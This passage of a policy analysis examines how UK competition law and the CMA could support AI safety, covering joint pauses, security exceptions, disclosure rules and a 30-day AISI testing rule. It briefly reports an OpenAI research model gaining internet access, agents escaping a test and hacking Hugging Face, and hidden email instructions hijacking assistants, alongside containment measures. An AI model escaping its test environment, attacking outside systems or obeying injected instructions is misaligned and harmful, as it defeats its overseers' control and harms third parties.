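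The main weakness of any British order is that it changes only British law. American developers could still face lawsuits at home and fines from the European Commission. An exemption in the United States would be far more valuable for an industry-wide pause.

### Is the legal fear exaggerated?

Competition law probably doesn't stop most kinds of safety cooperation. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that companies can cooperate on safety without affecting prices, output or the intensity of competition. It cites a 2014 joint statement by American regulators that sharing technical information about cyber threats was highly unlikely to reduce competition. Information about how a model escaped its test environment is very similar.

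Felstead concedes that most of the cooperation he discusses, other than pauses, may already be lawful. He argues that uncertainty can still deter companies, and Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer guidance. But a developer may also blame competition law when it does not want to show its problems to a rival. The companies' existing arrangements suggest that the law does little to stop them when they want to cooperate.

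A joint pause is different because it limits output whatever its purpose. Developers might use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. A company whose next model was behind schedule would have a strong incentive to claim that everyone's models needed more testing. Established developers might also choose a test that a smaller rival could not afford, or use a pause to keep selling old models at high prices.

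Felstead shares this concern and does not want a general exemption for AI developers. Brookings wants government oversight so that safety work does not hide anti-competitive alliances. Both are right to be cautious. Even a sincere pause would give companies a shared interest in prolonging it, which is a good reason for someone other than the developers to decide when it starts and ends.

### What a developer can do alone

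A developer can pause its own work without anyone's permission, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

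OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the systems that contain them. A central control can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are substantial improvements, and OpenAI did not need Anthropic or Google to agree to them.

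The Chapter I prohibition does not apply to a decision a company makes alone. It could have applied if OpenAI had asked its rivals beforehand to pause on the same day. OpenAI could safely publish the technical lessons of the pause afterwards if it did not use the announcement to coordinate future releases.

Felstead and Anthropic both think that one developer's pause achieves little, because rivals carry on. This is true if the aim is to give the world more time to prepare for more powerful models, but much less true if the developer has found a fault in its own systems. A model that might escape from OpenAI is dangerous whatever Google is doing. Pausing may also set a developer back less than developers fear. Less than seven weeks after the second pause ended, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's latest model was roughly level with the best in the world.

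But OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than a month in total, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A developer that needed to stop for a year would have much more to lose by acting alone.

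## Could competition remedies carry safety conditions?

The CMA could try to give someone other than the developer a say in whether a model is safe by adding a safety condition to a competition remedy. The condition could require a safety measure, such as outside testing, or protect one that a company already has. The CMA can protect existing measures fairly easily, and has begun to do so for mobile phones. It would find it much harder to make a developer let AISI test a model.

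There are four main possibilities:

- A rule that opens a company's product to rivals could include an exception for security. The CMA has proposed one for Apple's App Store.
- A disclosure rule could make a developer tell users about risks. The CMA floated the general idea in its 2023 reply to the AI white paper. The version that relies on the DMCC Act's "trust and transparency" purpose derives from the statute.
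- Merging companies could promise safety measures in return for clearance. This derives from the Enterprise Act's rules on merger remedies.
- Ministers or Parliament could change the law, for example by making AI safety a ground for intervening in mergers or by requiring the CMA to consult AISI. Both ideas derive from powers and duties in the existing Acts.

### Security exceptions

A rule that opens a product to rivals can also expose its users to criminals. If Apple had to let every developer's assistant read an iPhone's screen, a dishonest developer could collect people's bank details. But if the rule let Apple refuse whenever it cited security concerns, honest rivals might never get access.

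The CMA has had to deal with this problem since 22 October 2025, when it designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms (the operating systems, app stores and browsers on their phones and tablets). Both companies then offered voluntary commitments. Google's commitments cover how it reviews and ranks apps and uses developers' data, according to the CMA's *Google's mobile platform*. Apple's also cover interoperability requests, such as a request to use an iPhone function that Apple's own services already use.

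Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) sets out how the company will judge developers' interoperability requests. Apple will consider security, safety, privacy and system integrity, but also cost, likely demand, its intellectual property and its priorities for the year. It promises to explain each decision by reference to these criteria, though it does not promise to share any function, even if sharing it would be safe.

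In its response to 53 submissions on the commitments, the CMA accepted that Apple and Google might need to change their policies immediately to deal with a security problem, without consulting or warning developers. It also agreed that they should not publish everything about how they rank apps, because malicious developers could use the details to manipulate the results. The companies give the CMA those details in confidence. In both cases, the CMA treated security as a reason to ask less of the companies rather than to require a new protection.

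The commitments took effect on 1 April 2026, although most respondents had wanted formal conduct requirements. Macfarlanes' *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google* explains that such commitments have no basis in the DMCC Act, so the CMA cannot fine a company for breaking them. The CMA conceded that this was their main drawback, but thought they would bring results sooner and that the threat of formal requirements would encourage the companies to comply.

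The CMA also said it was unlikely to accept commitments where compliance was difficult to monitor or the company had little incentive to change. By that standard, a developer's promise to test its models thoroughly would be a poor candidate. Outsiders can measure how long Apple takes to review an app, but they can hardly tell whether a developer looked hard enough for a dangerous capability.

#### The "strictly necessary" test

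In June 2026 the CMA proposed a binding rule for Apple with a much tighter exception. Apple generally forbids apps that sell digital goods from linking to a website where customers can pay and the developer can avoid Apple's usual commission of up to 30%. Under the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), Apple would have to allow such links unless a restriction was "strictly necessary" to prevent malware, fraud, unlawful content or content harmful to children. Apple could stop a game from linking to a site that installs malicious software, but the existence of such sites would not justify banning every link. The CMA published the responses in August, but the CMA's *Apple’s mobile platform* listed no final decision as of 2 December.

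The CMA could put a similar exception into a rule for AI assistants. If the CMA designated Microsoft and made it open Word and Outlook to Claude, Microsoft could keep any protection strictly necessary to stop hidden instructions in an email from hijacking the assistant. The CMA might also let Microsoft refuse any assistant that had not passed an independent security test, an idea that derives from the DMCC Act. This condition would give Anthropic a commercial reason to have Claude tested, even though the CMA has not designated Anthropic. Copilot would have to pass the same test, because otherwise Microsoft could use it to delay rivals.

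This is probably the most useful safety condition the CMA could set under present law. The CMA would not need a separate safety purpose, because the exception would limit a rule that already promoted competition. But the test would apply only to assistants that wanted access to Microsoft's programs, and it would mainly protect the people who use those programs. An assistant could easily pass the test and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

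### Telling users about risks

If the CMA designated Microsoft and the designation covered Copilot, it might rely on the trust and transparency purpose to make Microsoft publish how often Copilot follows instructions hidden in emails. A law firm could use the figure to decide whether to let Copilot read its clients' letters.

The figure would be useful only if it were accurate. In its response on the mobile commitments, the CMA pointed to its power to appoint a "skilled person" to report on suspected non-compliance. If it suspected Microsoft of publishing a misleading figure, it could appoint an outside expert in testing AI systems to check it. The expert would have legal backing, but the CMA could appoint one only once it suspected a breach, and only to investigate that breach.

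Some test results are too dangerous to publish. The mobile commitments suggest a way to handle them, since Apple and Google publish some figures and give more sensitive ones only to the CMA. Microsoft could likewise publish Copilot's failure rate and give the emails that fooled Copilot only to the CMA. But the CMA would have to show that it needed the emails to check the published figure, because confidential information does not help users choose.

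The same difficulty limits what the CMA could demand about severe risks. It could perhaps require a developer to publish a short summary of its tests for dangerous capabilities, if evidence showed that business customers wanted one before choosing a model, but it could not justify making the developer publish a method for defeating the model's safeguards.

### A 30-day testing rule

Suppose the CMA has designated OpenAI for AI assistants and now tries to guarantee AISI's access directly. It proposes a conduct requirement under which OpenAI must give AISI access to every new frontier model, including a version without the usual safeguards, at least 30 days before releasing the model to the British public. This example is based on the DMCC Act.

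#### Purposes and permitted types

The rule would first have to serve one of the Act's three purposes. The fair dealing purpose concerns how OpenAI treats its users, and it would be hard to argue that OpenAI treats them unfairly whenever it releases a model that AISI has not seen. The open choices purpose is even less suitable, because giving AISI early access would not help anyone switch to Claude.

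The trust and transparency objective is the best candidate. AISI's findings could help users understand the new model, but AISI normally gives its detailed findings only to the developer, so the CMA would have to add a duty to publish at least a summary. However, OpenAI often could not safely publish the findings that matter most for public safety, so users would learn less from the testing when the model was more dangerous.

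The rule must also be of a permitted type, and none of the 13 types fits it well. The CMA can make OpenAI give information to "users or potential users", but AISI would be acting as an inspector, even if its staff also used ChatGPT. The CMA can also require reasonable notice of changes that would materially affect users. Thirty days' notice of a new model might well be reasonable, but notice does not include access to a version without safeguards.

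Even if ministers added outside testing to the permitted types, the rule would still lack a suitable purpose.

#### Proportionality

The CMA would also have to show that the rule was proportionate. Broadly, this means that the rule must work, that no less burdensome rule would work as well, and that its disadvantages must not outweigh its benefits.

The delay for British customers would depend on when AISI tested the models. If OpenAI released a new model every 60 days and each had to wait an extra 30, British customers would be one model behind half the time. If AISI tested during OpenAI's own final checks, there might be no delay. OpenAI could argue that AISI needed only two weeks, or that it did not need to see minor updates. These would be reasonable points, and the CMA could meet them by limiting the rule to models much more capable than the last.

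The CMA would have more trouble showing that the rule worked. OpenAI could release the model after 30 days whatever AISI had found, and could use it inside the company before the 30 days began. A smaller developer with a more dangerous model would not have to follow the rule. The CMA also could not order AISI to carry out the tests, so if AISI was too busy, OpenAI might wait a month without the model being tested.

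Section 19 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gives the CMA a little more discretion when it weighs benefits. Before it sets a requirement, the CMA must consider the likely direct and indirect benefits to consumers, and the Act's definition of a consumer is not limited to the designated firm's users. The CMA might therefore count the benefit to people whose bank avoided a cyberattack. But such benefits can only strengthen the case for a rule that already serves one of the three purposes.

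#### A legal challenge

OpenAI could ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the rule. Section 21 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* would make a challenge easier, because the CMA has to state in its notice which purpose the requirement serves, what consumer benefits it expects and which permitted type applies. OpenAI could dispute each point. The tribunal would probably give the CMA some latitude over whether testing takes two weeks or four, but not over whether AISI counts as a user.

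The CMA would probably lose. It would have a much better chance with a rule that gave business customers 30 days to try a new model before OpenAI withdrew the one they relied on. A hospital could then check that the new model still booked patients into the right clinic, and the NHS, if it were the customer, could ask AISI to help. But AISI would test the ordinary version with its safeguards on, perhaps after OpenAI had released it to everyone else.

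#### The same rule as a merger term

Suppose that Google wants to buy Anthropic, and the CMA finds a substantial lessening of competition because the two companies compete to supply models to businesses. Google offers to give AISI 30 days' access to all its future models. The CMA could not clear the merger on that basis, because the offer would still leave businesses with one fewer supplier.

The answer might change if both developers had been giving AISI more time for testing to win customers. The CMA could then treat less testing as a loss of quality and consider a promise to keep testing at the old level. Vodafone and Three's promise to upgrade their network is a rough parallel, because network quality was one of the things they competed on.

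Even then, the CMA might well prefer to block the deal, which would preserve competition between Google and Anthropic. A promise about testing would preserve only one result of that competition, and the CMA would have to monitor compliance for years as the models and tests changed.

### What two American states obtained from OpenAI

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety terms from OpenAI in return for not objecting to its corporate restructuring. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its 2024 plan for the restructuring would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the commercial business. After the attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

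The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that OpenAI made. On safety:

- the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders, when they deal with safety and security;
- the Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models;
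- the committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains similar terms and gives the state ways to monitor OpenAI. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's control or mission, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

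The power to halt a release goes further than any power described in accounts of Britain's 2024 bill, but it belongs to a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. The attorneys general gained no right to test a model or send in outside testers. The committee had held its main powers since September 2024, so the agreement mostly preserved an existing safeguard. That was still worthwhile because, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's original plan would have created an entirely separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety.

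Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she and California's attorney general would sue if they had to. The terms were already in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

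#### A different legal basis

The attorneys general could insist on safety because it was part of OpenAI's charitable purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice noted that for OpenAI this meant "all of humanity". California relied on a law that makes its attorney general responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. If OpenAI had been founded for a different purpose, such as restoring old churches, the attorneys general would have had to protect that purpose instead.

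Neither official had to find harm to competition. The charity's beneficiaries included the bystanders whom the CMA finds hard to protect. But the same approach would not work on Google or Meta, because they have shareholders but no charitable parent.

The CMA could impose terms like these only for a competition reason. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors. If Google bought Anthropic, it might want to abolish the trust. The CMA could require Google to keep the trust if its independence helped Anthropic to compete, but not simply because it might make Anthropic more careful.

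### Changing the law

If ministers added AI safety to the public interest grounds in the Enterprise Act, they could let Google buy Anthropic on condition that it promised to give AISI 30 days' access, even if the promise did nothing for competition.

The CMA could set the 30-day rule without a merger only if Parliament added a fourth purpose to the DMCC Act, such as protecting the public from serious harm caused by a designated activity. Even then, the rule would apply only to firms that the CMA had designated for their market power. If Parliament is going to legislate anyway, it would do better to give AISI a right to test every frontier model.

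A duty to consult AISI would be a smaller change and easier to justify. When the CMA opens an SMS investigation, section 11 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* requires it to send the notice to the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority. Parliament could add AISI to that list, and could also require the CMA to ask for AISI's advice before opening a product to AI agents. The Competition Reform Bill that the government announced in May 2026 could make both changes.

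The CMA can already ask AISI for advice, and AISI can respond to the CMA's public consultations. A duty to consult AISI would mainly ensure that the CMA sought its advice before settling on a remedy's design. It would not oblige any developer to give AISI a model.

### Objections to safety conditions

Some objections, such as mission creep, apply much more strongly to the 30-day rule than to a security exception. If the CMA took on AI safety, ministers might next ask it to protect jobs or reduce electricity use, and companies would find it harder to predict its decisions. The CMA already has to consider security when it opens a product to rivals, so an exception would hardly add to its job. A general testing rule would expand that job, which is a good reason to leave the decision on such a rule to Parliament.

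#### Costs that favour incumbents

Safety conditions can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A £5 million round of tests would take 0.02% of annual revenue at a company with sales of £25 billion, but 10% at one with sales of £50 million, which might stop competing as a result.

A safety condition that applies only to designated firms largely avoids putting smaller rivals at a disadvantage, because designated firms are all very large. The independent test for access to Word would not avoid this, because Microsoft could easily afford to test Copilot, while a start-up might struggle to pay for the same test. The CMA could reduce the problem by, for instance, making the test cheaper for assistants that can only read a document and stricter for those that can send emails or delete files.

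#### Safety as a pretext

Companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate risks when a rival asks for access. FSFE, a free software campaign group, argued in its submission to the CMA that Apple restricted software installation mainly for commercial reasons, rather than for security or privacy. Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for more open browsers and web apps, complained that Apple had not committed to share its functions even with security conditions attached. It also quoted the web developer Bruce Lawson, who asked why Apple had built a function at all if sharing it did not fit Apple's priorities.

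These critics are right that Apple's commitments leave it too much room. The Coalition for App Fairness, which represents app developers, wanted the CMA to remove the criterion about Apple's priorities and to stop Apple from refusing access because it had a competing product. Even with both changes, Apple could still have refused access for a real security reason. The CMA kept the criterion but had Apple explain it more fully.

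The proposed rule on payment links deals with the problem better. Apple argued that links to outside websites would expose users to fraud and data theft. The CMA noted that Apple already lets apps take payment outside its own system for physical goods and services, such as groceries or taxi rides, and understood that Apple made this distinction for operational reasons, not because the risks differed. The proposal would let Apple tell customers they were leaving its payment system, but only on a single screen in neutral language, so that it could not scare them into staying.

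The CMA could use the same method with AI. If Microsoft said that Claude must not send emails without the user's approval, the CMA could ask whether Copilot sends emails without approval. AISI could advise on whether the risk was real, and it would have no commercial interest in the answer.

#### Limited expertise

Apple warned the CMA in 2025 that "bureaucrats, not engineers" could end up making decisions about its product design, weakening privacy and security. Apple was defending its own control, but the concern is fair. A competition official who decides how an AI agent should handle passwords could easily make the agent less safe.

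The CMA can avoid some of these mistakes by setting the result it wants and leaving the engineering to the company. It can also appoint outside experts and ask for AISI's advice. This should be enough to judge whether Microsoft needs a particular protection in Outlook. But deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the CMA has no mandate to do.

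#### American trade pressure

Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. British ministers had already delayed the frontier AI bill to align with his administration, so they might well be nervous about a safety condition too.

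Security exceptions should cause little trouble, because they leave American companies with more control over their products. A 30-day rule that applied only to OpenAI would be much more provocative. Ministers could reply that Delaware and California had asked OpenAI for a committee that can stop a release, which goes further than requiring a month of testing. But that might not impress the White House, which has often opposed the states' efforts to regulate AI. Britain could more easily defend a testing duty that Parliament imposed on every frontier developer, including Chinese ones, than a rule the CMA wrote for a single American company.
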